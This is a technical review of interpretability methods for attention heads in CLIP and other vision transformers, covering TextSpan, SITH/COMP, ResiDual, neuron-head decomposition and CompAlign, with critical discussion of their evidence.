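### Checking the texts against images

The simplest check is to look at the images that score highest for each text. Gandelsman and colleagues took the first texts of several heads and retrieved the images for which the head's contribution had the largest dot product with each text. They also did this for three heads chosen at random, using the first ten texts of each. In most cases the images matched the text. They judged the matches by eye, without scoring them or testing whether other texts might have fitted the same images equally well.

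Heatmaps for single heads provide a stricter check. If a text describes something visible, the patches showing it should supply most of the score. For each image, Gandelsman and colleagues drew heatmaps for the two texts with the largest and smallest values for the head being checked, the smallest usually being negative. For the text about an isosceles triangle, the patches containing triangles contributed most.

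Splitting a head's score by image patch can help show whether a label fits. Suppose a head's list of descriptions includes "Photo taken in Paris, France", and an image of the Eiffel Tower at dusk scores 3.0 on that description. If the tower's patches contribute 2.6 of the total and the sky's contribute 0.4, the label fits. If those contributions are reversed, the head may be responding to evening light, which happened to be common in the pictures of Paris.

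Heatmaps are less useful for heads that respond to properties with no particular place in the image, because almost any heatmap could look reasonable. For example, the season can show in the trees, the light and people's clothes, and the number of objects isn't located at any single object.

#### Finding similar images with one head

Gandelsman and colleagues also used single heads to search for similar images. CLIP normally measures the similarity of two images from their full representations, which combine all the information the model has encoded about them, whereas a single head gives a narrower measure. The method computes the dot product between the head's contribution to a starting image's representation and its contribution to that of every other image in the dataset, then returns the images with the highest values.

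For the same starting image, different heads return different neighbors. In one example, a color head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned pictures with two objects. This could help someone find photographs with the same colors as a given one, whatever they show.

The dot product is higher for long vectors as well as similar ones, so an image to which the head contributes strongly can outrank one that matches better. For example, if the starting image has the vector (2, 0), its dot product with an identical vector is 4, but with (3, 3) it is 6.

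Madasu and colleagues' tool, CLIP-InterpreT, instead uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. It can also combine all heads with the same label. A search for images similar to a picture of a tiger, using the color heads of a ViT-B-32 model, returned four images that contained orange, black and green. For a picture of the Taj Mahal, a search using one head of a ViT-B-16 model returned buildings in a similar style, while a search using another head returned structures against an open sky.

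These searches don't use any text, so the evidence they provide about a head doesn't depend on the candidate pool. They are weaker evidence for a particular label, because the search uses everything the head contributed, and a person who already knows that the head is called "colors" will look for shared colors in the results. Neither group reports how often the retrieved images match the label, or whether people could guess it from the images alone.

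### Heads without a clear role

More than half of the 64 heads fail the four-out-of-five rule. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for heads without a clear role.

A head's list of texts may be mixed because the head doesn't correspond to any coherent property. Training rewards the model for matching images with texts, not for having heads that are easy to describe. A head might also do two unrelated jobs. The list for L20H12 is mixed but doesn't look random, with two texts about numbers, two about the look of the picture (old film grain and detailed illustration), and one about a beach at sunset.

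Another possibility is that the head tracks a single property that no text in the pool describes. TextSpan always returns m texts, however badly they fit, so it would return whichever texts happen to point partly in the right direction, and the list would look like a jumble.

The remaining explanation is that heads work together, and only their sum has a coherent role. Suppose one axis of the embedding space stands for season and another for color. For an image with season value s and color value k, one head might write (s, k) and another (s, −k). Each head's output varies along both axes, so each head's list would mix seasons with colors. Their sum is (2s, 0), which depends only on the season.

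These explanations need different tests. If a larger pool turned a head's mixed list into a clear one, that would show that the original pool lacked the right text. To test whether heads cooperate, researchers could add up the contributions of a group and run TextSpan, unchanged, on the sum. Choosing the groups is difficult because 64 heads form 2,016 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Gandelsman and colleagues leave such combinations to future work, and their results don't establish how many heads each explanation covers.

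The published lists may also make some heads look less coherent than they are. They contain only five of the 60 texts and omit how much variance each explains. If the first text explained half the variance and the next four explained 2% each, those four would matter little. A mixed list would be evidence of a mixed head if all five explained about the same amount.

### How the pool shapes the result

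A missing text can leave a head with no description or with a wrong one. In the worked example, suppose "round" had not been in the pool. TextSpan would still take "red" first, then "rose", the only text left. By then, the method would have removed everything "rose" had in common with "red", shrinking its vector to (0, 0.6), which points in exactly the direction of "round". A reader who saw the list "red, rose" might reasonably conclude that the head detects flowers, when it actually tracks color and shape. The same can happen in a real list, especially near the end, where each text represents only the part of its vector that remains after removing what it shares with the earlier texts.

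The number of texts per property also matters. A head can have five colors at the top of its list only if the pool contains five colors that differ enough from each other. Gandelsman and colleagues added texts for the patterns they had already noticed, so the pool had plenty of colors and letters. A property that ChatGPT mentioned once could fill only one place in a list, and the head would then look mixed. This probably favors the kinds of heads that the researchers found first. The extra texts didn't create those heads, since TextSpan chooses a text only if the head's contributions vary along that text's direction. But the share of heads in each category partly reflects how the researchers built the pool.

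The choice of images limits the descriptions in a similar way. If every image in the dataset were a daytime photograph, a head that separates day from night would have nearly constant contributions, and TextSpan would describe it by whatever minor variation was left. "An image with dogs" is among the first five texts of six different heads. Dogs may be especially important in CLIP's representations, or the analysis may have used many images of dogs, since ImageNet has more than 100 breeds among its 1,000 categories. Gentile and colleagues criticize TextSpan for depending on a dataset and for giving one description to a whole head. Their own method uses the weights instead.

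### The label is a reader's summary

TextSpan outputs only a list of texts for each head. A person, or in later work a language model, then reads the list and chooses a label, such as "colors", for what the texts have in common. Several labels can fit the same list.

Gandelsman and colleagues, for example, call L23H10 a "counting" head, which suggests that it registers how many objects are in the picture. Two of its first five texts describe a number of people or subjects, but the other three are about numbers themselves, such as "The number fifteen". A head that responded to both written digits and groups of things would produce the same list. "Numbers" would be a safer label because it doesn't imply that the head counts anything.

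The texts for L23H14 are about dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats. "Animals" covers three of them, too few for the rule above. "Things that move" covers all five and would make L23H14 the thirtieth head with a clear theme. The list can't show which label is right, so one would have to look at how the head responds to animals that are lying still, or to cars.

Labels can also be so broad that they fit any list of texts. In Madasu and colleagues' 2025 study, ChatGPT labeled L21H5, one of the mixed heads in the table, "Descriptive", and all three judging models classified each of its five texts as a match. The matches are correct because every text in the pool describes an image, but the label doesn't indicate which images would change the head's contribution.

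## Describing directions within a head

A label such as "colors" describes a head's entire output, but a head in ViT-L can write along 64 independent directions. The label doesn't indicate whether the head has separate directions for red and blue, or whether some of its directions are unrelated to color. This matters most when someone edits the model, because removing the head removes everything it writes, even if only one color was causing a problem.

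TextSpan lists several texts per head, but it selects them to cover the head's whole output. Researchers have since tried to describe smaller units, such as directions in a head's weights, the main directions in its outputs, and, in an older type of CLIP, pairs of one neuron and one head.

### Splitting a head's weights

The method of Gentile and colleagues, called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), starts from the value-output matrix W, which turns the vector z at a position into what the head copies from there. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation that works on any matrix, rewrites W as a sum of simple parts:

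Wz = σ₁(u₁·z)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·z)v₂ + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄·z)v₆₄

Each part has a reading direction u, a writing direction v and a strength σ, known as its singular value. The dot product u·z measures how much of the reading direction the input z contains. The head multiplies this by σ and adds that much of the writing direction v. The matrix has rank 64, so there are 64 parts, ordered by strength.

Suppose the first part has a strength of 4 and the second a strength of 1. If a patch vector has dot products of 0.5 and 0.2 with the two reading directions, the head copies 2v₁ + 0.2v₂, scaled by the attention weight. The first part contributes more because it is stronger and the patch matches it better.

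Gentile and colleagues applied this to the 64 heads that Gandelsman and colleagues had described with TextSpan, which gives 4,096 parts. They concentrated on the writing directions because these directly affect the image representation. To compare a writing direction with texts, they passed it through CLIP's final normalization and projection, as if it were the class token's final vector.

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint embedding space. To correct for this, Gentile and colleagues also subtracted an average image vector from each direction and an average text vector from each text. They took the average image vector from CC12M, a large dataset of captioned images. SITH therefore relies on some image data, although the paper's title suggests it is "data-free". Finding the directions themselves doesn't require running images through the model.

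### Choosing words for a direction

The simplest way to describe a direction is to list the k texts from a candidate pool that are most similar to it, which is called top-k selection. This tends to describe only part of the direction. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool contains "red" and "apple" but no text that combines them, the closest match leaves out half of the meaning, and further matches may just be synonyms of the first.

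Another option is to build the direction from several texts. Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP) picks the text closest to the direction, calculates its weight, and subtracts the weighted text. It then picks the text closest to the remainder, recalculates the weights of all the chosen texts, and repeats. The weights can't be negative, so the texts describe only what the direction contains. However, the texts chosen to fill in the remainder may have little to do with each other.

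COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), the algorithm that Gentile and colleagues developed, changes only how the next text is picked. Each candidate γ gets the score

score(γ) = r·γ + λ × (average of γ·γⱼ over the texts γⱼ already chosen)

where r is the remainder. The first term rewards a text for explaining what is still missing. The second rewards it for resembling the texts already on the list, and λ sets how much this counts. In the first round there is nothing to resemble, so only the first term applies. If λ is 0, COMP is the same as NNOMP.

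Suppose the list already contains "red", and λ is 0.3. The text "telephone" has a dot product of 0.30 with the remainder and 0.10 with "red", so its score is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.33. For "scarlet", the dot products are 0.20 and 0.80, so its score is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.44. COMP picks "scarlet" because its score is higher, whereas NNOMP would pick "telephone" because it explains more of the remainder.

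The candidates came from ConceptNet 5.5, a public collection of general knowledge with about 1.35 million words and phrases. Gentile and colleagues also tried TextSpan's much smaller pool and two others, with 15,000 and 153,000 entries. ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions for every method and list length. ConceptNet also includes sexual and violent terms, which some other pools filter out. CLIP learned about such content from the internet, so a pool without those terms can't describe the directions that encode it.

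### What the directions describe

The table shows four writing directions, the five concepts COMP chose for each, and the weight of each concept. The last column gives the theme of the head's TextSpan list.

| Direction | Concepts | Theme of the head |
|---|---|---|
| L23H8, strongest | pink red (0.31), red telephone (0.16), red and white factors (0.15), scarlet reds (0.15), red background (0.14) | Color |
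| L22H7, strongest | late december (0.19), winterwear (0.18), barren trees in winter (0.17), winter buds (0.16), winter in valley (0.14) | Season |
| L21H11, fourth strongest | ocean beach (0.13), surf culture (0.12), sandiego (0.11), catalina island (0.11), southern california (0.02) | Named places |
| L20H4, strongest | two girls (0.21), doublepack (0.21), two combatants (0.19), comedy duos (0.17), two credit cards (0.16) | Number |

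Each direction fits its head's theme but is narrower. The list for L20H4 is especially persuasive because girls, credit cards and comedians have little in common except that there are two of each.

After red, the next strongest writing directions of L23H8 correspond to purple, blue, orange, and a mixture of yellow and blue. To make the model rely less on red, one could in principle weaken only the red direction.

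The reading directions are harder to interpret. In L23H8, the part that writes red reads something yellowish, and the part that writes blue reads yellow. Gentile and colleagues take this as a sign that reading and writing directions share a theme, in this case color. It does not show that the head turns yellow objects blue. An input can also have a negative dot product with the reading direction, and the head then adds the opposite of the writing direction. COMP uses only positive weights, so each list describes only one end of a direction.

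Descriptions of reading directions are also somewhat less reliable than those of writing directions. CLIP's final projection was trained on vectors that have passed through every layer, but a reading direction applies to vectors that have not yet entered the head. COMP's reconstructions were slightly worse for reading directions.

SITH also suggests themes for two heads whose TextSpan lists fail the four-out-of-five rule. The strongest writing directions of L23H0 are about wax, leather, steel and paper, so Gentile and colleagues call it a head for materials. They call L23H11 a head for letters. Its concepts include strings such as "fnma", "feal" and "fulah", which all start with the same letter and would never appear in a pool of image descriptions. The best-matching images often have the letters in their watermarks. Both cases fit the idea that some heads look mixed only because the pool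 has no text for what they do.

Many concepts make sense only after someone has guessed the theme. For example, one direction in a larger model, ViT-H, has the concepts "lakers and celtics", "rhododendron viscosum", "green purple" and "purplish green". The Lakers and Celtics are basketball teams that play in purple and green, respectively. The short names for directions, such as "green, purple", are again a reader's summary of the list.

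### How well the descriptions fit

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with top-k selection and NNOMP on two measures, using lists of 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. Coherence is a score from 1 to 5 that GPT-5-mini gave each list for how clearly its concepts shared one theme.

Top-k lists were coherent but gave poor reconstructions, and longer lists hardly helped. NNOMP reconstructed the directions well but often chose unrelated concepts, even in lists of five. COMP reconstructed them almost as well as NNOMP, and its lists were more coherent. These results held in all of the last four layers, with reconstruction and coherence both improving toward the final layer.

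The coherence result needs some caution because COMP explicitly favors texts that resemble each other, which makes its lists likely to be more coherent than NNOMP's. The judge sees only the list, not the direction, so a high score shows that the concepts belong together, not that they describe the direction correctly. If a direction combines two unrelated things, an incoherent list describes it better, and COMP is biased against such lists. The fidelity measure limits this problem, because a list that leaves out half of a direction can't reconstruct it well. No method reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues think some directions partly encode information with no simple name.

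They also tested whether the missing part matters by replacing all the writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions and measuring zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. Accuracy barely fell, so the concepts seem to retain what these tasks need from the last layer, but the other 23 layers still had their original weights. The result also doesn't show which description of a direction is better, because a list of concepts can preserve the right vector without giving a reader the right idea of it.

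#### Comparing descriptions with images

Gentile and colleagues also ran a test with images. For each writing direction, they searched CC12M for the images whose class token, at the head's layer, was most similar to the direction. A model that can process images then compared a collage of four such images with the list of concepts and gave a score of 0, 1 or 2. SITH's scores were high in all four layers, and highest in the last. TextSpan scored lower, both with its original pool and with ConceptNet, so the larger pool doesn't fully explain SITH's advantage.

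The scoring was lenient. The judge had instructions to be imaginative and to accept symbolic or metaphorical links, and two matching images out of four were enough for the top score. The comparison also favors SITH in one respect, because a narrow direction is easier to match with a few images than a whole head is.

This test supports the claim that a direction means "red" in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that this head writes "red" when CLIP processes a picture. The class token at a given layer contains what all the earlier heads and MLPs have added, so if its vector for a picture of a fire engine points toward "red", another head may have added that component.

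### Changing single directions

Each direction in a head has its own strength, so researchers can adjust one direction by changing one number. Gentile and colleagues adapted CLIP this way to three classification tasks without further training. They compared each direction's concepts with concepts related to the task's categories, then strengthened the relevant directions and weakened the others by up to 20%.

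| Dataset | Unchanged | Random changes | Changes based on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.5% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

The gains are small, but the random changes slightly lowered accuracy in all three cases, so the concepts seem to carry some information about what each direction does. Removing directions related to backgrounds had a larger effect on a test with misleading backgrounds.

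An attempt to make CLIP return the safe counterpart of an unsafe text or image query had less effect. Gentile and colleagues set the strength of clearly unsafe directions to 0 and that of moderately unsafe ones to −1, which reverses their contribution to the head's output. The right safe text then appeared in the top ten results for 40.4% of unsafe image queries, up from 38.9%, and the right safe image for 29.5% of unsafe text queries, up from 29.3%. Safe-CLIP, which other researchers trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 62.3% and 46.3%. Much of the unsafe content probably lies outside the directions that the method selected, or outside the last four layers.

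#### What fine-tuning changes

Gentile and colleagues also used SITH to study fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). They trained the value and output matrices of the last four layers on datasets of flowers, pets or birds. They then compared each head's writing directions before and after fine-tuning, giving more weight to stronger directions. The directions stayed very similar, whether training could change the matrices freely or used LoRA, which restricts the change to a few directions.

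To see what did change, they subtracted the old value-output matrix from the new one, split the difference into directions, and described each one with COMP. After training on flowers, for example, the descriptions of the strongest directions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". GPT-5-mini rated most of the directions as relevant to the new task.

That judgment was also lenient, because one relevant concept in a list of five was enough to pass. For the flower task, "relevant" included any nature or outdoor environment, so the "ocean beach" direction of L21H11 would probably have passed before any training on flowers. The finding that the original directions survive depends on what the researchers trained, though not on this judge. They compared only value-output matrices, not the query and key weights that determine where a head attends.

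### Heads with matching roles in other CLIP models

The supplement to Gentile and colleagues' paper includes the strongest directions of selected heads in three more models. Two are OpenCLIP models, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-H/14. The third, MobileCLIP-L/14, was trained with a different method.

| Role | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-H/14 | MobileCLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | L23H8 | L11H2 | L31H13 | |
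| Locations | L22H2 | | L31H12 | L22H10 |
| People | L23H4 | | L31H7 | |
| Letters | L23H11 | | L31H11 | |
| Materials | L23H0 | | | L23H13 |

An empty cell means the supplement doesn't show such a head, though the model may still have one. MobileCLIP also has a head for numbers, L22H0, whose strongest directions separate 4, 6 and 8 from each other.

The specialized heads that Gentile and colleagues show in different models match in theme, but their individual directions differ. The color head's strongest writing direction is red in ViT-L, black in ViT-B/32 and indigo in ViT-H. Their project page says the "exact same" specialized heads appear in very different models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They also chose which heads to show, and they don't report how many heads in one model have a counterpart in another. Still, the supplement shows color heads in models of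 three sizes, which would be unlikely if heads specialized at random. Similar training data may partly explain the match.

All the heads in the table are in the last two layers of their models. This may be because of how late layers work, or because SITH gives its clearest results there.

### What the weights leave out

The value-output matrix shows what a head could write given the right input, but not which inputs occur. Suppose one part of a head has a strength of 5, but typical patches have a dot product of only 0.1 with its reading direction. This part then adds 0.5 times its writing direction. A second part, with a strength of 2 and a typical dot product of 1, adds 2 times its writing direction. SITH would rank the first part higher, although the second contributes four times as much in practice.

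The matrix also contains no information about where the head attends. If a head's attention almost never falls on people, its directions for "two girls" may have little effect on any image. Gentile and colleagues mention both points in a footnote and hope to extend the method to the query and key weights.

Singular value decomposition is a convenient way to take the matrix apart, but nothing guarantees that each direction it returns represents a separate concept in the model. The directions are always perpendicular, while concepts such as "red" and "orange" overlap. The decomposition also isn't unique if two parts have the same strength, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span would work equally well.

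### The main directions of a head's outputs

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, ran 80,000 ImageNet images through several models and applied principal component analysis to each head's outputs. This ranks directions by how much the outputs vary along them, so a direction that is absent from the outputs comes last, however strong it is in the weights.

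They measured the dimensionality of the outputs in two ways. One is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The other, TwoNN, estimates how many numbers it takes to specify an output if the outputs lie on a curved surface. The table gives averages over the 16 heads in a layer of OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

| Layer | Components for 99% of variance | TwoNN estimate | Variance explained by the first component |
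|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 50% |
| 8 | 57.6 | 28.1 | 15% |
| 14 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 61.9 | 25.7 | 9% |
| 23 | 60.2 | 19.1 | 9% |

Basile and colleagues conclude that heads have low-dimensional outputs, but this depends on the measure of dimension. About 19 numbers could describe each output of a typical head in the last layer, yet the outputs together spread over about 60 of the 64 available directions. Similarly, one number specifies a point on a coiled wire, although the wire extends in three directions. Methods that describe a head with a list of straight directions, such as TextSpan and SITH, have to account for the roughly 60 directions.

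The last column is the most direct evidence against relying on one description per head. In the last four layers, the most important component explains only about a tenth of a head's variation on average, so a description that fits that component perfectly could still miss most of the head's output.

#### One component or several

Basile and colleagues also tested how much of a head's TextSpan list comes from the head's first component. They used matching pursuit to choose five texts for this component alone and compared them with TextSpan's five. Their agreement score is the number of standard deviations between the similarity of the two lists and the average similarity of TextSpan's choices to the whole pool of texts. They also show in an appendix that TextSpan is close to an older matching-pursuit method.

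The score for L22H8, the head for letters, was 4.93. The first component gave the letters F, P, T, X and B, three of which are also on the TextSpan list. For L20H8 the score was only 0.02, and the lists had little in common except scenery. Of the 64 heads, 14 scored above 2 and 29 scored below 1.

A head can have a theme and still score low. L23H8 and L22H11 both have TextSpan lists about color, but the first scored 3.73 and the second 0.58. In L23H8, the main component is about color, while the theme of L22H11 seems to be spread over several components.

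#### Do the components depend on the images?

Principal components come from a particular set of images, so they might change with the set. Basile and colleagues compared the components found on ImageNet with those found on 13 other datasets, including photographs of scenes, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, sketches and random noise. They matched each component from one dataset with the most similar remaining component from the other and calculated

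similarity = √(Σ sₙ² / Σ (wₙw′ₙ)²)

where w and w′ are the weights of the components in the two datasets, and sₙ is the cosine similarity of the nth matched pair multiplied by their weights. The result is 1 if the components are identical. Gentile and colleagues later adapted this measure for their fine-tuning experiment.

In early layers, the components were almost the same for every dataset. In late layers, similarity was generally lower, and only a few heads stood out for each dataset. L22H7, the head for seasons, stood out on satellite images and scenes. L23H10, whose TextSpan list is about numbers, stood out on handwritten digits and house numbers, which supports the label "numbers" over "counting". L23H1 stood out on the digits too, but also on random noise, so it probably doesn't respond specifically to digits.

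#### Reweighting the components

If components have separate roles, strengthening the right ones should help with a particular task. Basile and colleagues' technique, ResiDual, multiplies each principal component of a head's output by its own learned weight. They kept the components from ImageNet and learned only the weights, using labeled images from ten datasets. For OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the average accuracies were:

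| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70% | 41% |
| One learned weight per head | 84% | 70% |
| One learned weight per component of each head | 91% | 85% |
| One learned weight per component of the final output | 84% | 64% |
| A learned matrix applied to the final output | 91% | 75% |

The second and third rows suggest that a head contains information worth separating, because treating it as a single unit gave lower accuracy. The version with one weight per component also has many more weights (about 13,200), which may explain some of its advantage. But the learned matrix in the last row has about 590,000 weights and still did worse on house numbers. Information about the digits seems to exist in separate components of the heads but to get mixed with other information when the model adds everything up.

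This doesn't show that a person could name the components. Training found weights that worked, whatever the components meant, and another way of dividing up the heads might have worked as well.

Basile and colleagues compared what each head writes to the class token with what it writes to the patch vectors, which matter for vision-language models such as LLaVA. L22H7 had almost the same components in both, with a similarity of 0.98. L22H8 had a similarity of only 0.31, the lowest in the last four layers. At the patches, the texts for L22H8's first component were a mixture that included an irregular shape and italic text, and individual letters appeared only in the second component. "Letters" is therefore a much better label for what L22H8 adds to the class token than for what it adds to the patches.

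### Pairs of neurons and heads

Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, an older type of image network, instead of a vision transformer. Their output doesn't split into one contribution per layer, because the network applies a nonlinear function after each addition. Their only attention layer is at the end, where it combines the features from all positions into the image representation. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits this layer's output into contributions from pairs of a neuron and a head.

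They look within heads because there are too few heads for each concept to have its own. The model they studied has 48 heads, but CLIP distinguishes far more than 48 concepts, so each head must carry several. This is a good argument against expecting one concept per head, and it applies to vision transformers too. A head could still have a broad theme, such as colors, and carry dozens of concepts within it. Splitting heads into directions reduces the shortage but doesn't remove it, because even the 4,096 directions in SITH's analysis are few compared with the 1.35 million entries in ConceptNet.

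The contribution of neuron n through head h is

(α₀a₀ + α₁a₁ + … + α_K a_K) × w

where each a is the neuron's activation at one position, each α is the head's attention weight for that position, and w is the neuron's row in the head's value-output matrix. Everything in the brackets adds up to a single number, which changes with the image. The vector w doesn't change.

Bu and Gandelsman approximated each neuron-head pair's contribution by one direction and found that accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. With one direction per neuron, summed over all the heads, accuracy fell to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron raised it only to 70.0%. The first result follows almost directly from the formula, since a number multiplied by a fixed vector always lies along one direction. The result for neurons is more informative because it shows that different heads map the same neuron's signal to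 different directions, and that this affects accuracy.

Most pairs contribute little and can be ignored. Keeping the top 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about 5%. The top 20% still included many thousands of pairs.

In one example, neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. TextSpan describes the head alone with the words "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which suggest neither butterflies nor clothing. The link to clothing was visible only in the images, because the words for the neuron-head pair don't refer to clothing and the pair's direction is much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

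To find more such cases, Bu and Gandelsman asked ChatGPT to compare the top images of six neurons with those of their pairs, then checked a few pairs per neuron by hand. Each neuron had several pairs with a narrower meaning. But many pairs still responded to unrelated things, and even the butterfly pair had one image in its top ten that didn't fit.

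## Vision transformers without a text encoder

TextSpan and SITH describe a head by comparing what it writes with texts, which works because CLIP puts images and texts in the same space. Most vision transformers have no such space. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learn to classify labeled images, while DINO and DINOv2 learn from unlabeled images by producing matching outputs for different views of the same picture. The heads of these models also write vectors that add up to an image representation, but the models have no text encoder to produce text vectors for comparison.

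A classifier can partly substitute for a text encoder, because its last matrix has one direction for each category. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* calls ImageNet's 1,000 categories a makeshift dictionary and explains that a list of categories can't cover every level of description. For example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". When Joseph applied a classifier to single patches, it labeled the center of a green apple "bagel". DINO and DINOv2 don't learn categories, so they lack this substitute.

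In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) use CLIP's text encoder to interpret vision transformers that lack one. They split a model's image representation into contributions, map each one into CLIP's space, and describe it there with text.

### Splitting other architectures

Researchers derived the split of CLIP's output into head contributions by hand, and many other models would need a new derivation because their architectures differ. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighboring patches between stages. MaxViT combines convolutions with two kinds of restricted attention. Some models average the final patch vectors instead of using a class token.

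RepDecompose, the first part of the method, automates the derivation. When a model runs, standard software can record every operation that led to the output, which is known as the computation graph. RepDecompose starts at the final representation and works backward:

1. At an addition, it follows both inputs and keeps their pieces separate.
2. At any other linear operation, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, it applies the operation to each piece.
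3. Where the model sums over heads or positions, it keeps the terms apart.
4. At a nonlinear operation, it stops and returns the output of that operation as one piece.

Concatenating head outputs also counts as a sum, because each output can be padded with zeros. For example, concatenating (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives (1, 2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 4). RepDecompose handles layer normalization the same way the CLIP decomposition does.

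Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at the input of every head and MLP. Without these cuts, the algorithm would continue into earlier layers and return a very large number of indirect contributions. The results therefore cover only direct contributions, as in CLIP, and each convolutional block is not divided further.

They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of whole layers, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy soon fell to zero. In the four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers, and ablating MaxViT's last four layers barely lowered its accuracy. Useful information seems to be spread over more layers in these models, so the rule of studying only the last four layers, used for CLIP, doesn't apply to them. The analysis covers 65 components each in DeiT, DINO and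 DINOv2 (60 heads and five MLPs), 134 in Swin and 156 in MaxViT, and combines everything earlier into a single remainder.

### Translating contributions into CLIP's space

CompAlign, the second part, learns one linear map f for each component. The translated contributions should add up to CLIP's representation of the same image:

f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f_N(c_N) ≈ z_CLIP

This requirement concerns only the sum, so many sets of maps could meet it. For example, if two heads always write the same vector, one set of maps could give each head half of the translated signal, while another could give all of it to the first head. Both sets fit equally well, but with the second set, the second head would appear to do nothing.

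Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore want the maps to meet two conditions:

- **Order within a component.** If u is no longer than v, then fᵢ(u) is no longer than fᵢ(v).
- **Order between components.** If u is no longer than v, then fᵢ(u) is no longer than fⱼ(v), for any two components i and j.

Suppose a head's output varies twice as much with shape as with texture. A map that shrank the shape directions to a quarter of their length would make TextSpan list textures first. The first condition rules out such a map. The second prevents a map from making a minor component look like a major one.

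They prove that the two conditions together require

fᵢᵀfᵢ = kI

for every component, with the same constant k. Each map must be an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) multiplied by a common scale. The proof is short. If u and v have the same length, each is no longer than the other, so the first condition forces fᵢ(u) and fᵢ(v) to have the same length too. Since fᵢ is linear, it must multiply all lengths by one constant, and the second condition makes this constant the same for all maps. A linear map that does this also preserves angles, because lengths determine dot products:

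u·v = ¼(‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖²)

(The printed proof has a plus sign in place of the minus, but the theorem holds.)

Training minimizes the loss

L = average of [1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first term measures how far the translated sum points away from CLIP's representation, averaged over images. The second, the regularizer, penalizes maps that aren't orthogonal but doesn't force them to be, so the trained maps meet the two conditions approximately. k can be set to 1 without loss of generality because cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale. Training needs images but no labels.

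#### How good is the translation?

DeiT has a classifier, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could check the translation against the model's own category directions. They ran TextSpan on each component with those directions as candidates to get a reference list of ten categories for each component. They then translated the component's contributions and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's embeddings of the category names as candidates, which gave a second list. The match rate is the average share of categories that appear on both lists.

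| Method | Match rate | Cosine distance from CLIP's representation |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no regularizer | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Even with CompAlign, fewer than two of the ten categories match on average. Ten categories drawn at random from 1,000 would give a match rate of about 0.01, so the translation preserves some information about individual components, but it is a weak basis for labeling any one of them. Most of the improvement over a single map comes from the separate maps, and the regularizer adds only 0.03.

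Exact matches are a strict measure, since "bookcase" doesn't count as a match for "library". In the paper's example, the reference list contains only furniture, fittings and rooms, such as a wardrobe, a desk and a barbershop. CompAlign's list has three exact matches (bathtub, dining table and shoji screen) and three related entries (filing cabinet, bakery and bookstore). The other four are a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a gyromitra (a mushroom). Someone might still guess "interiors" from this list, but with much less confidence.

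The paper reports this check only for DeiT. The translation could be better or worse for DINO and DINOv2, which have no categories of their own to compare with. The translation also can't produce a good description of a property that CLIP doesn't represent.

### Scoring components for a feature

Balasubramanian and colleagues don't give each component a label. They score every pair of a component and a feature, such as "pattern" or "location". They describe the feature with a few example texts, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", embed these with CLIP, and make the resulting vectors perpendicular to each other. The score is

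average over j of corr(bⱼ·fᵢ(cᵢ), bⱼ·z)

where each b is one of these vectors, z is the sum of all the translated contributions, and the correlation is across images. A high score means that a component's output rises and falls with the full representation along the feature's directions.

Because the score is a correlation, it measures how consistently a component tracks a feature, regardless of how much of the feature the component supplies. Suppose the full representation has values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on "spotted" for four images. A component that writes 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scores 1, while one that writes 0, 1, 0 and 1 scores 0.45, although its output varies much more.

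To test the scores, the researchers also ranked the components by how closely each one's similarity to a text followed CLIP's own similarity between the image and that text. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Ranking components for a feature | Ranking features for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
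| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

Agreement was highest for locations and animals and lower for some other features, such as shape in DINOv2 (0.510). However, both rankings use the same translated contributions. If CompAlign translated a head wrongly, the error would affect both, so these numbers don't make up for the low match rate.

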